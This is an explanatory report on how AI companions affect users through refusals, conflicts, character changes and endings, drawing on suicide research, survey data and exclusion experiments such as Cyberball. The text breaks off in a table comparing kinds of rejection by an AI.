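# How AI companions should handle rejection, conflict and the end of a relationship

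## What counts as rejection, conflict or an ending with an AI companion?

An AI companion is a conversational AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not its maker sold it for that purpose. Replika and Character.AI, two of the best known, are mainly for companionship and let people create or choose a character and talk to it for months. Others, such as ChatGPT, began as general assistants and became companions because people used them that way.

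Companions do not always please their users. They contradict people, decline requests and close conversations, and companies alter them or take them offline. Some of the users on the other end are thinking about suicide, and trouble in a close relationship often comes before a mental health crisis. How a companion should behave at such moments is therefore partly a question of suicide prevention. (Anyone in the United States who is thinking about suicide can call or text 988 at any hour; many other countries have similar lines.)

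### Companions by design and by use

One way to define AI companions is by what their makers intended. *Counterfeit Companionship*, a report by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, defines companion products as language-model applications whose main use is human-like interaction. The report cites a count of at least 337 active, revenue-earning companion products worldwide, more than a third of them released in 2025.

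Defining AI companions as products designed for companionship misses most of the people concerned. For *The Rise of AI Companions*, Rainie and Husser (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use chatbots for social, emotional or personal purposes and asked which one they used most. ChatGPT was the answer for 54%, Google's Gemini for 27% and Character.AI for 1%. All the products not listed in the questionnaire, including Replika, together accounted for another 1%.

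Many users seem to enter AI companionship without looking for it. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts in a Reddit community of more than 27,000 people with AI partners, and found that companionship tended to grow out of practical use. The posts the community liked best are a poor guide to the average user, but they do show that companionship can begin this way. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025) traces this to qualities that chatbots share however companies market them, such as personalised replies, constant availability and endless tolerance. Participants in that study described deep attachment to the AI while denying that it had sentience or rights.

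### Where the personality comes from

What a user experiences as one character is the joint product of several pieces of software.

The largest part of an AI companion is the underlying model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Further training shapes how warm it sounds, how readily it agrees and what it will not discuss. The model also receives persona instructions, which the software places before the conversation, often out of the user's sight. They might specify a name, a teasing sense of humour and a fondness for astronomy. Companies write some of these instructions and users write others. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), the main report on the Rainie and Husser survey, 28% of companion users had told their chatbot how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised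 its personality.

In most products, the model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Instead, the software stores notes or old messages and adds the relevant ones to the text the model receives. If a companion asks how a job interview went, the software has retrieved a line about the interview. Safety filters are programs that check what the user writes, what the model writes, or both. A filter can block a reply, add a helpline number or hand the conversation to a different model. OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that it had begun to reroute sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.

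Several parts of the system shape each reply. The software combines the user's message with the persona instructions, some stored memories and the recent conversation. The model then writes an answer, and the filters let it through or intervene. The user sees only the answer, which seems to come from one speaker, and has no good way of telling which part was responsible. A suddenly cold reply could come from a new model, a lost memory, an edited instruction or a filter triggered by one word, but the user may think the companion's feelings have changed.

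*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, groups the same mechanisms by where a company can intervene: the model (for example, its training data), the product (how it presents helplines) or policy (when to escalate to a human). A companion that handles rejection badly may need changes to any of these, since retraining the model will not fix a clumsy filter.

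### Four events

Four kinds of event can go wrong between a user and a companion. They differ in what happens and in who sets it off.

| Event | Who starts it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | The system, in answer to something the user has said | A user is certain that a friend has dropped her, and the companion suggests that the friend may just be busy. |
| Refusal | The system, usually under rules that the company set | A user asks for a sexual scene and the companion declines to write it. |
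| Ending | The user, the system or the company | A user deletes the app, the system closes a chat after repeated abuse, or the company shuts the service down. |
| Change of character | Usually the company, sometimes the system or the user | After an update, a companion that has used a pet name for a year turns formal. |

Rejection has no row because it is a feeling, and any of the four can cause it. The same refusal can seem like a software limit to one user and a snub to another. Conflict is narrower, because it begins only when the user contests a disagreement or refusal rather than letting it go.

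One event can also fit more than one row. A refusal sometimes ends the conversation, and Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off someone in crisis may itself harm them. If a user discloses distress and the software reroutes them to a different model, the companion's manner may change just after the user has said something difficult. The user may feel the companion pull away, even though the company meant the switch as a safety measure.

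Who starts the event matters mostly because it affects how much warning the user gets. A company that plans to retire a companion can tell people weeks ahead, but when a filter closes a chat, the user gets no notice and has to make sense of it alone.

Hurt feelings seem fairly uncommon in ordinary use. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center's report, 4% of companion users said their chatbot at times hurts their feelings, 17% said they often or sometimes feel judged after using it, and 35% said it agrees with them too much. Most said they would miss talking to AI about personal matters if they lost access (24% a lot and 40% a bit), while 36% said they would not miss it at all. Most respondents had probably not been through such a loss, and people are not always good at predicting how they would feel.

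### How many adults use companions

Published figures for adult use vary widely, mostly because definitions differ. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026. It found that 49% used chatbots. One in ten adults used them for emotional support or advice, rising to one in five among those under 30. A chart from the same survey, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (Pew Research Center, 2026), shows that 4% used them for companionship.

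In May 2026, Rainie and Husser reported a much higher number, classing 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users". The number is higher because they defined companionship broadly in their screening questions. They counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including to amuse or entertain themselves, which 66% of the group had done.

The surveys' results are closer on narrower questions. Of the 27%, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters, or about 10% of adult internet users. A fifth had turned to AI when lonely, or about 5% of internet users, and 9% had used it for romantic chat, or a little over 2%. The first two results are close to Pew's 10% and 4%, even though the surveys worded their questions differently and one covered only people who are online. Together, they suggest that in the United States in 2026, around one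 adult in ten takes personal troubles to a chatbot and around one in twenty goes to it for company. Use appears to be more common among adolescents.

Fewer people are attached to an AI companion than use one, but the share is not tiny. The 31% of companion users who call their AI a friend are roughly 8% of adult internet users, and the 24% who would miss it a lot are between 6% and 7%.

### Suicide terms and the number of users at risk

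A few terms from suicide research need fixed meanings, because everyday speech blurs them.

*Suicidal ideation* means thoughts of being dead or of ending one's life. It ranges from a passive wish not to be alive to active thoughts with a plan and an intention to act. *Suicidal behaviour* means preparing for or making a suicide attempt, including an attempt that the person or someone else stops. Most people with suicidal thoughts never make an attempt. Saltz and Leibowicz stress that people move towards crisis and back towards stability, sometimes within one conversation.

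A *risk factor* is anything associated with a higher chance of suicide, whether or not it is a cause. Examples include depression, social isolation and a history of trauma. Saltz and Leibowicz call past suicide attempts and past self-harm the most reliable indicators. A *precipitant* is an event shortly before a suicidal act that may have helped to trigger it, such as a break-up or an arrest. A divorce may be a risk factor even five years later, and if it happened last week it may also be a precipitant.

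Neither allows anyone to predict what a particular person will do. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, a co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, who estimated that three or four of every hundred people at high risk would die by suicide over the next couple of years. A clinician who treats all hundred as about to die will be wrong about nearly all of them, and a text-only companion, which usually lacks the person's history, has less information than the clinician.

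In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. In the terms above, that is mostly ideation, at the serious end. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of users showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It meant a worrying kind of attachment, such as exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

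At the 800 million weekly users OpenAI announced in 2025, 0.15% is 1.2 million people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, gives a newer count of more than 900 million weekly users but no new rate. The October rate appears to be the latest OpenAI has published. Nobody outside the company can say whether it has held steady, but if it has, the number would now be at least 1.35 million people for each category.

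The 0.15% figure is best treated as a rough order of magnitude. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially, that some users fall into both categories (so the two figures do not add up to 0.3%), and that detecting rare events produces false alarms. In a hypothetical case where 1,500 of a million users are planning suicide, a detector that finds all of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will flag about 2,500 people, about 1,000 of them by mistake. The user figure also misses people who only hint at their plans or never mention them, because it counts only explicit indicators. OpenAI did not clinically interview the users it counted, so the estimate describes conversations rather than diagnoses.

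### When a death follows a conversation

AI companions have so many users that some will die by suicide soon after talking to one. The timing alone doesn't establish that the last conversation caused the death.

One difficulty is that distress can lead people to talk to a chatbot in the first place. A respondent to the Elon survey described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings "without fear of judgment or action", which suggests the feelings came before the conversation. If people at high risk of suicide are more likely to confide in a chatbot, suicides will be correlated with these conversations even where the conversations had no effect. Statisticians call this confounding, and it affects nearly every question about companions and suicide.

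A recent chat before a suicide can be a coincidence. Among more than 900 million weekly users, some would die by suicide in any week whatever the software did, and many of them would leave a recent chat behind. That chat is dated, complete and easy to quote, while a month of bad sleep or an argument at home leaves almost no record. As a result, the chat can seem more important in accounts of the death than it was in the person's life.

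NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT and kept them from her parents, therapist and best friend. She had left her job earlier that year and was looking for another. She was anxious and sleeping badly, and by late November she was using the word depression. The conversations may have given her some relief, but they may also have made it easier not to tell a person who could have helped. The case is hard to judge because the sequence of events is consistent with either effect or both.

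Suicide almost always has several causes, and a companion's words can be one of them, so the presence of other causes doesn't mean the conversation played no part. OpenAI, which faces lawsuits over its users' mental health, has said that such cases involve many factors that the first court filings often leave out. Suicide does generally involve many factors, but a defendant would also be expected to make this argument.

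Better evidence would come from comparing people at similar risk who did and did not go through the event. This is hard to do for disagreements and refusals, because what the user says helps cause them. Updates and shutdowns are easier to study. When a company changes a companion for everyone on the same day, the date doesn't depend on how any one user was feeling, so researchers could compare signs of crisis before and after it if they had the company's data.

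## How do rejection and conflict act as triggers for suicide?

Many people who attempt suicide have recently quarrelled with someone or lost a relationship, but far more people go through the same things and never become suicidal. Two leading psychological theories explain both facts by proposing that certain conditions lead a person to think about suicide and different conditions determine whether that person acts.

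### How rejection may lead to suicidal thoughts

The psychologist Thomas Joiner proposed the interpersonal theory of suicide in 2005, and Van Orden, Witte and colleagues restated it in a testable form in *The Interpersonal Theory of Suicide* (2010). The theory centres on two painful states of mind: *thwarted belongingness*, the sense of being alone and disconnected from other people, and *perceived burdensomeness*, the belief that one's life is a liability to them. According to *Why do adolescents attempt suicide?* (2024), a systematic review, these two states first produce passive suicidal ideation. This can turn into an active wish to die if the person also loses hope that either state will change.

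Rejection easily fits the first step. *First- and Second-Generation Psychological Theories of Suicidal Behaviour* (2024) gives the loss of a spouse as an example of damage to the need to belong. Being fired could work through the other belief, if the person starts to feel that they take more from their family than they contribute. In this theory, an event does harm through what the person comes to believe afterwards, so two people whose partners leave may fare very differently if one of them has a sister who phones every evening.

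*The integrated motivational–volitional model of suicidal behaviour* (O'Connor and Kirtley, 2018) describes people who feel defeated or humiliated and then come to feel trapped. In this model, social rejection and loss are among the forms of defeat. The trap may be external, such as a situation the person can't leave, or internal, when the person wants to escape their own thoughts and feelings. Suicidal ideation begins when suicide starts to look like the only way out.

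O'Connor and Kirtley expect defeat to be more likely to lead to entrapment in people who brood or who struggle to solve social problems. Entrapment is less likely to lead to suicidal thoughts in people who have reasons for living, feel connected to others or can picture something good ahead. People who believe that others expect perfection of them are quicker to see a setback as a defeat. Each episode of distress that brings on suicidal thoughts also makes it easier for the next one to do so.

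If the model is right, an AI companion could affect either step. A companion that spends three hours helping a user go back over a break-up may be making the brooding worse, even if it sounds kind. Helping the user decide whom to see at the weekend might help. This is an inference from O'Connor and Kirtley's model, which was not about chatbots.

The evidence for this first stage is mixed. O'Connor and Kirtley cite a study of people with bipolar disorder in which defeat predicted suicidal ideation four months later, through entrapment. In a sample of American college students, defeat was directly associated with suicidal ideation, and entrapment did not link the two. But the researchers measured both at the same time, so the study was a poor test of whether one leads to the other. The evidence for the interpersonal theory has a similar problem. *The interpersonal theory of suicide* (Chu, Buchman-Schmitt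 and colleagues, 2017) pooled a decade of research and found only modest effects for the combinations of beliefs that the theory predicts. Other combinations of the same variables had similar effects. These factors seem to matter, but nobody has established how they work together.

### What else a person needs before acting

*The interpersonal theory of suicide* proposes that a suicide attempt requires capability as well as suicidal thoughts. Capability means a reduced fear of death and a higher tolerance of pain. People acquire it through repeated painful or frightening experiences, which deter them less over time. Childhood maltreatment and earlier suicide attempts can both have this effect. Someone who lacks this capability may feel both alone and a burden for years and never come close to acting.

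O'Connor and Kirtley think capability is only one of the factors that help turn suicidal thoughts into acts. Their list also includes access to the means of suicide, knowing someone who has attempted it, impulsivity, having a plan, mental images of one's own death and past suicidal behaviour. They describe a study that compared college students who had attempted suicide with those who had only thought about it. The two groups differed on the second-stage factors, but had similar levels of the first-stage ones once the researchers considered the factors together.

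Both theories place rejection mainly in the first stage. A break-up should therefore make suicidal thoughts more likely. It should lead to suicidal behaviour only through those thoughts, and only in people who already have the other factors the theories require. Researchers can test this prediction against dated records of events, thoughts and behaviour.

### What investigators record after a suicide

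The largest body of evidence on what precedes suicide in the United States comes from death investigations. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* (Fowler, Vos and colleagues, October 2026) reports the 2023 figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's National Violent Death Reporting System. The figures cover 44,966 suicides in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, although California, Florida and Texas supplied full records from only some of their counties.

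The records gave at least one circumstance for 38,329 of these deaths. Among those people:

- 50.3% had a diagnosed mental health problem
- 31.3% had been through a crisis in the previous two weeks or faced one in the next two
- 24.9% had an intimate partner problem
- 15.3% had had an argument or conflict.

One death can appear under all four headings, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once. Partner problems were a little more common among men (25.8%) than women (21.7%). Diagnosed mental health problems were much more common among women (65.5%) than men (46.2%).

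These figures come from death certificates, coroners' or medical examiners' records and police reports. For each death, a trained abstractor reads these documents and codes the circumstances that investigators thought relevant. State programmes check at least 5% of cases a second time, which catches coding mistakes but can't recover something that nobody told the police. Fowler and colleagues caution that medical and mental health information often comes from relatives and friends and is only as complete as their knowledge. For example, a husband will probably remember last night's argument but may never have known about his wife's depression.

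The labels are also broad. According to the University of Georgia's *One in five suicides involved intimate partner problems*, an intimate partner problem can be a divorce, separation, break-up, argument, conflict or violence. The 24.9% therefore includes people who argued with their partners and stayed together as well as people whose partners had left them, so it is not the share of suicides that followed a rejection.

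A more serious limitation is that these figures cover only people who died. To find out whether partner problems raise the risk of suicide, researchers would need to know how common the same problems were among similar people who lived. Fowler and colleagues could not calculate rates by circumstance because nobody knows how many people in the population were in each one.

The strength of the association between partner problems and suicide depends on how common those problems are among comparable living people, as some made-up figures show. An odds ratio divides the odds of something in one group by the odds in another, where the odds are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio of 1 means no difference. Among those who died by suicide, 24.9% had a partner problem. If 5% of comparable living people had one, the odds ratio would be about 6. If 10% did, it would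 be about 3, and if 25% did, it would be about 1, meaning no association.

Interviews with people who survive an attempt have the same problem. Lübbert, Bahlmann and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Distinguishable Clinical Profiles Between Single Suicide Attempters and Re-Attempters*, studied 212 psychiatric inpatients in Germany. About 61% gave interpersonal conflict as a motive, slightly more than gave hopelessness (59%). Only 25% mentioned feeling a burden and 24% feeling disconnected, the two states of mind central to Joiner's theory. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because people in distress don't usually describe themselves in a psychologist's terms. The study had no comparison group of people who had not made an attempt, so it cannot show that conflict raised anyone's risk.

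The proportion also varies widely between hospitals. Fegan and Doherty (2019), in *Adjustment Disorder and Suicidal Behaviours Presenting in the General Medical Setting*, reviewed 20 studies. In one from Nepal, 72% of patients named interpersonal conflict as the trigger, while in one from Bangalore, 58% had no identifiable trigger. Family life may well differ between the two places, but doctors there also ask different questions and record the answers differently.

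Comparisons with married men point to a link between break-ups and suicide. Orygen's *World-first study reveals heartbreaking risk factor in men's suicide* summarises an international review, which found that divorced men had 2.8 times the odds of dying by suicide of married men. For separated men under 34, the odds were about eight times as high. The psychology news site PsyPost adds that most of the evidence concerns formal marriages, so researchers still need to measure break-ups more consistently across different kinds of partnership. Divorced men may also have differed from married men before the divorce. Heavy drinking, for instance, can contribute to both divorce and suicide.

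### Comparing people with themselves

A case-crossover study avoids much of this trouble because each person serves as their own control. Researchers ask someone who has attempted suicide what happened in a short period just before the attempt, such as the last six hours, and during the same hours the previous day. If quarrels are a regular part of that person's life, they should appear about equally often in both periods.

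Suppose researchers interview 100 people after a suicide attempt and find that 24 had quarrelled with someone only in the hours before the attempt, 8 only in the earlier period, and 68 in both periods or neither. Those 68 people don't affect the odds ratio, because their answers were the same for both periods. The odds ratio is 24 divided by 8, or 3.

Bagge, Glenn and Lee (2013) used this design in *Quantifying the impact of recent negative life events on suicide attempts* and identified acute negative interpersonal events as a near-term warning sign. Their result is stronger evidence than the death records because anything that stays the same from one day to the next, such as a person's sex, childhood or long-standing diagnosis, can't explain the difference between the two periods.

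Factors that change from one day to the next can still bias the comparison. For example, someone who has been drinking may be more likely both to start an argument and to attempt suicide. Memory can also bias it, because people who have survived an attempt have usually gone over the hours before it many times but may have forgotten a similar quarrel the day before. And since everyone in such a study has attempted suicide, it can't show how often people quarrel without making an attempt.

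### Following 143 young adults day by day

To learn how rejection and conflict act as triggers, researchers need records of uneventful days as well as terrible ones. For *Interpersonal and targeted rejection life stressors are proximal risk factors*, Scott, Malcolm and colleagues (2025) recruited 143 people aged 18 to 35. All were receiving mental health care and had reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour in the previous four months.

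Interviewers saw participants up to four times over a year. Each time, they used a calendar to review the preceding months, with holidays, emails and text messages to help pin down dates. They asked about life events before suicidal thoughts so that discussing the thoughts would not affect how participants described the events. The interviews produced 64,731 days of data, and participants reported suicidal ideation on 13,899 of those days, more than one in five. Forty-five people reported suicidal behaviour, on a total of 104 occasions.

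A team of two to four raters, rather than the participants themselves, judged how bad each event was. An interviewer described the event to them but left out the person's feelings, symptoms and suicidal history. The raters then scored how severely the event would affect a typical person in the same circumstances, on a scale from 1 to 5, and discarded anything that scored 1. A depressed person may remember an ordinary disagreement as a catastrophe, so if participants had rated their own events, researchers might have mistaken the depression for an effect of the disagreement.

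The raters kept 1,989 events. They classed 1,197 as interpersonal and 263 of those as social rejection, and 99 events met all three criteria for targeted rejection. The first criterion is intent. Someone must clearly mean to reject the person, for example by saying that the relationship is over, so friends drifting apart doesn't qualify. The second is isolated impact. Only one person can be directly affected, so a lay-off of a whole department doesn't qualify. The third is social demotion, the loss of a relationship or of social standing, which rudeness from a stranger doesn't cause. Typical examples of targeted rejection are being left by a partner and being fired.

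Scott and colleagues then tested whether suicidal ideation or behaviour was more likely on days when a person's stress was worse than usual for them, and on the day after. They controlled for the previous day's ideation and behaviour and for the other types of event. "Yes" in the table marks a statistically significant association.

| Type of event | Ideation, same day | Behaviour, same day | Ideation, next day | Behaviour, next day |
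|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not interpersonal | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Interpersonal, without rejection | Yes | No | No | No |
| Social rejection, not targeted | Yes | No | No | No |
| Targeted rejection | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The University of Pittsburgh's *Interpersonal and Targeted Rejection Life Stressors Are Proximal Risk Factors* found that targeted rejection was the only type of event associated with suicidal behaviour on the following day. The lead author, Lori Scott, said that clinicians should ask about targeted rejection when they assess acute risk.

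The next-day effect of targeted rejection on behaviour was significantly stronger than that of interpersonal events without rejection, but not significantly stronger than that of other social rejection or of events that didn't involve other people. The study is therefore decent evidence that being left is more dangerous than having an argument, but it doesn't settle whether being left is more dangerous than, say, a frightening diagnosis.

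The bottom row also fits poorly with both theories. If rejection leads to suicidal behaviour by causing suicidal thoughts, those thoughts should also have increased the next day, but they did not. Scott and colleagues suggest that targeted rejection may also act on the second stage, by making people more impulsive or impairing their decisions. Alternatively, the study may have missed an increase in suicidal thoughts, because the researchers recorded them only as present or absent. A person who went from a vague wish not to wake up to a definite plan would count as unchanged. The study could also have missed thoughts that flared up and faded within a few hours.

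### What the "60%" means

Scott and colleagues write that each increase in the severity of targeted rejection raised the chances of suicidal behaviour by 60%, on the same day and the next. Read literally, this is wrong, because they calculated the figure with the formula odds/(1 + odds) but used the odds ratio in place of the odds. An odds ratio of 1.5 gives 1.5/2.5, or 60%, but an odds ratio of 1, which means no effect, gives 1/2, or 50%. The reported 60% therefore corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.5.

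The figures for same-day suicidal ideation also need to be converted to odds ratios. They range from 52% for non-interpersonal events (an odds ratio of roughly 1.1) to 57% for targeted rejection (roughly 1.3).

The paper describes the size of the increase in severity as one unit in one passage and as one standard deviation, a measure of how much scores typically vary, in another. One point on the severity scale is more plausible, since Scott and colleagues label their estimates as unstandardised. Targeted rejections were also so rare, at 99 in nearly 65,000 days, that a standard deviation of the daily scores would probably be well under one point, while every event the raters kept scored at least 1.5.

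### Reasons for doubt

The most obvious weakness is the reliance on participants' memory. Few people can say with confidence whether they had a passing thought of death on a particular day three months ago. Scott and colleagues acknowledge that participants may use a break-up as a landmark, recalling the suicidal thoughts near it and forgetting the others. That would make break-ups appear to be associated with suicidal thoughts on the same day even if they were not. Suicidal behaviour is probably easier to date than a thought, so this problem should affect the results for behaviour less.

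A suicidal crisis could also cause the rejection or conflict, and the same-day results don't show which came first. A person in crisis may frighten a partner, miss work or pick a fight, which may lead to a break-up or dismissal. Psychologists call this stress generation. It is less likely to explain the next-day result, because the rejection came a day earlier and the analysis adjusted for suicidal behaviour on the day of the rejection. But a crisis could still have been building for weeks and led first to the break-up and then to the attempt.

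Raters sometimes disagreed about what counted as targeted rejection. When an independent rater classified a random tenth of the events from written summaries, agreement with the original team was 0.61 for targeted rejection and 0.73 for whether an event was interpersonal at all, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The independent rater had less information than the original team, who could question the interviewer. Because the raters did not know who had been suicidal, their mistakes were more likely to weaken a real effect than to create a false one. But there were only 99 events, so reclassifying a few could change the result.

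The sample limits how widely the finding applies. Of the participants, 83.2% were female at birth, whereas Fowler and colleagues count nearly four male suicides for every female one. All of the participants were young, in treatment and recently suicidal. Scott and colleagues also had to combine actual attempts, interrupted attempts and preparations, because each was too rare to analyse alone, so the study doesn't show which of them rejection affects. Earlier studies of adolescents, which they summarise, had conflicting results on targeted rejection and suicide attempts.

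*Interpersonal life stressors as proximal risk factors for suicide ideation and behavior*, an earlier version of the same study, is another reason for caution. It covered the same number of young adults over the same 16 months but reached different conclusions. Interpersonal stress in general predicted both ideation and behaviour on the next day. Rejection stood out for ideation, and no type of event stood out for behaviour. The published paper found no next-day effect on ideation, and targeted rejection stood out for behaviour. The earlier abstract mentions controls for other stress, alcohol, drugs and self-injury, but not for the previous day's suicidal thoughts and behaviour, which the published analysis included. That may well explain the change. The later analysis looks like the better one, but a finding that changes this much with the choice of controls needs to be tested in a second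 sample.

Other research suggests that controlling for earlier suicidal ideation matters. *Don't Miss the Moment* (2022) reviewed studies in which people answered questions repeatedly during daily life. Across these studies, earlier ideation was the strongest predictor of later ideation, and sometimes the only one. One study linked negative interpersonal events to more ideation the next day, but it did not control for earlier ideation.

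### Why a real trigger can predict so little

Participants reported suicidal behaviour on 104 occasions in 64,731 days, which is about 0.16% a day, or one day in 622. If the odds ratio of 1.5 is correct and entirely causal, the rate would rise to about 0.24%, or one day in 415. That is a large relative increase, but it amounts to eight extra occasions in every 10,000 days.

Actual rejections scored more than one point, so this example understates their effect. If each point multiplied the odds by 1.5, a rejection rated 3 would multiply them by about 3.4 and raise the daily chance of suicidal behaviour to roughly 0.5%, while one rated 5, the worst possible, would raise it to about 1.2%. These are rough illustrations based on an average, and some people's risk is far higher. Even at a rating of 5, nearly 99 days in 100 would pass without suicidal behaviour, although everyone in the group had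 been suicidal within the past few months.

Suicide is rarer still in the population as a whole. Fowler and colleagues give a rate of 14.7 per 100,000 people in 2023. If an event multiplied a person's risk tenfold for an entire year, more than 99.8% of those who went through it would not die by suicide that year.

So rejection can help explain why someone acted on a certain day and still be nearly useless for predicting who will act. Other risk factors are also poor predictors. *Testing the Integrated Motivational-Volitional Model of suicidal behavior* (2026) reports that, after some 50 years of research, known risk factors predict suicide deaths only slightly better than chance.

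An AI companion that started a crisis handover whenever a user mentioned a break-up would almost always be wrong, and it would teach people not to mention their break-ups. Ignoring the break-up would also be a mistake. Scott and colleagues want clinicians to ask about recent rejection, which is still worthwhile despite the low base rate because asking does little harm when the answer is no. For a companion, the useful follow-up is to ask whether the person is having thoughts of suicide now, since the answer is a better guide to their risk over the next few hours than the break-up is.

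## Does rejection by a machine hurt as rejection by a person does?

The research linking rejection to suicide is about rejection by other people. Scott and colleagues classed an event as social rejection only if its most salient feature was rejection by another person, so being dropped by a chatbot would not have counted. Their results matter for AI companions only if rejection by software affects people in a similar way. Experiments suggest that it does for the first few minutes, though perhaps less strongly. There is much less evidence about later effects.

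### Cyberball step by step

Much of what psychologists know about exclusion comes from Cyberball, a ball-tossing computer game that dates from 2000. A typical session goes like this:

1. The researchers give the participant a cover story. In *Social Exclusion Shifts Personal Network Scope*, they called the game a mental visualisation task and said that the other two players were students from nearby colleges.
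2. The participant sees three figures on a screen, one of which is their own, and throws the ball to one of the others whenever it arrives.
3. The other players are really part of the program. For some participants they share the ball equally. For the rest, as the game's inventor explains in Scientific American's *The Pain of Exclusion*, they throw it to the participant once or twice at the start and never again.
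4. After a few minutes the game stops, and the participant answers questions about their mood and four needs: belonging, self-esteem, control and meaningful existence (the sense that one matters and that others notice one's presence).

Who gets left out is random, so the two groups should be alike beforehand, and any consistent difference in their answers should come from the game.

*The Ordinal Effects of Ostracism* (Hartgerink, van Beest and colleagues, 2015) pooled 120 Cyberball studies with 11,869 players and found a large gap between excluded and included players. On the first measure taken after the game, excluded players scored 1.36 standard deviations worse than included ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the average excluded player felt worse than about 91% of included players. On the last measure, taken on average just under five minutes after the game, the gap was about 0.73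 standard deviations, so the average excluded player felt worse than roughly 77% of included players. The first and last measures were often different questionnaires, so the drop is only a rough guide to how fast people recover.

### When the players know it is a computer

Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004), in *How low can you go?*, looked for a version of the game in which exclusion would not hurt. In their first experiment, some participants believed they were playing with people and others believed they were playing with a computer. Exclusion lowered self-reported belonging, control, self-esteem and meaningful existence by comparable amounts in both groups. The second experiment also varied whether the other players were supposedly choosing where to throw or following a script, and exclusion was about equally unpleasant in every version.

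People who say that a machine's rejection hurts as much as a person's often have this result in mind. The experiments were small for such a strong claim. Hartgerink and colleagues list 62 participants in the first and 77 in the second, with immediate effects of 1.63 and 1.75 standard deviations in the baseline versions. They estimate that the effect differed by only 0.11 between the two versions of the first experiment, presumably the human and computer ones.

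But the study had only 62 people in four groups, or about 15 in each, so its estimate is very imprecise. Hartgerink and colleagues give the standard error as 0.32, which would mean the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. Their standard errors look too small for the sample sizes, however, and appear to be variances (squared standard errors). If so, the range is more like −1.2 to 1.0. The study is good evidence that exclusion by a computer hurts, but weak evidence that it hurts as much as exclusion by people.

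Later work supports the first of those conclusions. Jauch, Rudert and Greifeneder (2022), in *Social pain by non-social agents*, found that people excluded by a computer felt hurt and also punished it, which suggests they took its behaviour somewhat personally.

The evidence that rejection by a machine hurts as much as rejection by a person looks weaker. *Who Ignores You Matters* (2025), a preregistered study, tested 117 people in a manufacturing scenario where a human, humanoid robot or industrial robot co-worker either included or ignored them. Being ignored threatened belonging, self-esteem and meaningful existence, most strongly when the co-worker was human and least when it was an industrial robot. The more human the co-worker seemed, the more inclusion satisfied people's needs and the more exclusion threatened them.

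If the same pattern holds for chatbots, a warm, human-sounding companion with a name and a good memory may help a lonely user more than a plain assistant would, but it may also hurt them more when it turns cold.

### Robots and algorithms that turn people down

Cyberball measures the effect of being ignored. Nobody tells players they have been excluded, so they have to infer it from where the ball goes. A companion that refuses a request or ends a relationship usually does so in words, so experiments with explicit rejection resemble that situation more closely.

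In *The bionic blues* (Nash, Lea and colleagues, 2018), people played Connect 4 with a human-sized robot. Afterwards the robot said it would like to see them again, said it would not, or said nothing about it. The people it rejected had lower self-esteem than either of the other groups. Acceptance did not raise self-esteem compared with hearing nothing. Rejection did not make participants think worse of robots in general.

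Erel, Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Excluded by Robots*, built a physical version of Cyberball with two robots that looked nothing like people, one resembling a desk lamp and the other a ball rolling on a dome. A hidden magnetic arm moved a real ball around a table, and each of 36 participants received 4, 13 or 29 of the 39 throws. Those who received 4 reported less control, belonging and meaningful existence than those who received an equal share, and their mood was worse, but their self-esteem was not significantly lower.

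The published test statistics imply that the number of throws accounted for about 80% of the variation in reported control, 56% in meaningful existence and 51% in belonging. These effects are very large, but the estimates are imprecise because each group had only 12 people. The figure for control needs extra caution because a person who hardly ever gets the ball does have little control over the game. The study had no group excluded by humans, so it can't show whether rejection by the robots hurt as much as rejection by people would have.

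Erel and colleagues included one measure that doesn't depend on people describing their feelings and would be hard to fake to please a researcher. They timed how quickly participants recognised words on a screen. People are normally slower with negative words, unless the words fit something already on their minds. The excluded group showed no such delay for words like "invisible", while the other two groups did.

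Being turned down for a job is a more consequential kind of rejection. *Why Always Me?* (Arlinghaus, Schedler and Maier, 2025) compared job rejections by a human with rejections by an algorithm. According to a summary from Universität Bielefeld, the immediate feelings were comparable, but rejection by a human led to more self-blame and more rumination (going over what had happened again and again). This difference may matter more for suicide prevention than the initial sting, because in O'Connor and Kirtley's model, brooding helps turn a defeat into a feeling of being trapped. If so, a rejection by software that people feel just as keenly but dwell on less should be less dangerous.

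None of these set-ups is much like an AI companion. Text chatbots are closer, and *Applying a Text-Based Affective Dialogue System in Psychological Research* (2014) presents case studies with one, including a study of social exclusion. It also cites earlier findings that people apply social rules to a computer if it uses words, is interactive and fills a role usually filled by a human. So a companion doesn't need a face or a body to provoke a social reaction. But a chatbot from 2014 had little in common with today's companions, and participants who meet a system in a laboratory have no existing relationship with it to lose.

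### Three cases against the criteria for targeted rejection

Scott and colleagues reserved the term targeted rejection for events in which one person clearly intended to reject another, only the rejected person was directly affected, and that person lost a relationship or social standing. Nothing an AI system does on its own can qualify, because the rejection must come from a person. Without that requirement, the remaining criteria separate three situations that users might all describe as being rejected by an AI.

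| Event | Intent to reject | Isolated impact | Loss of a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A companion tells one user that it is leaving them | In its wording, yes | Yes | Yes, if the user can no longer reach it |
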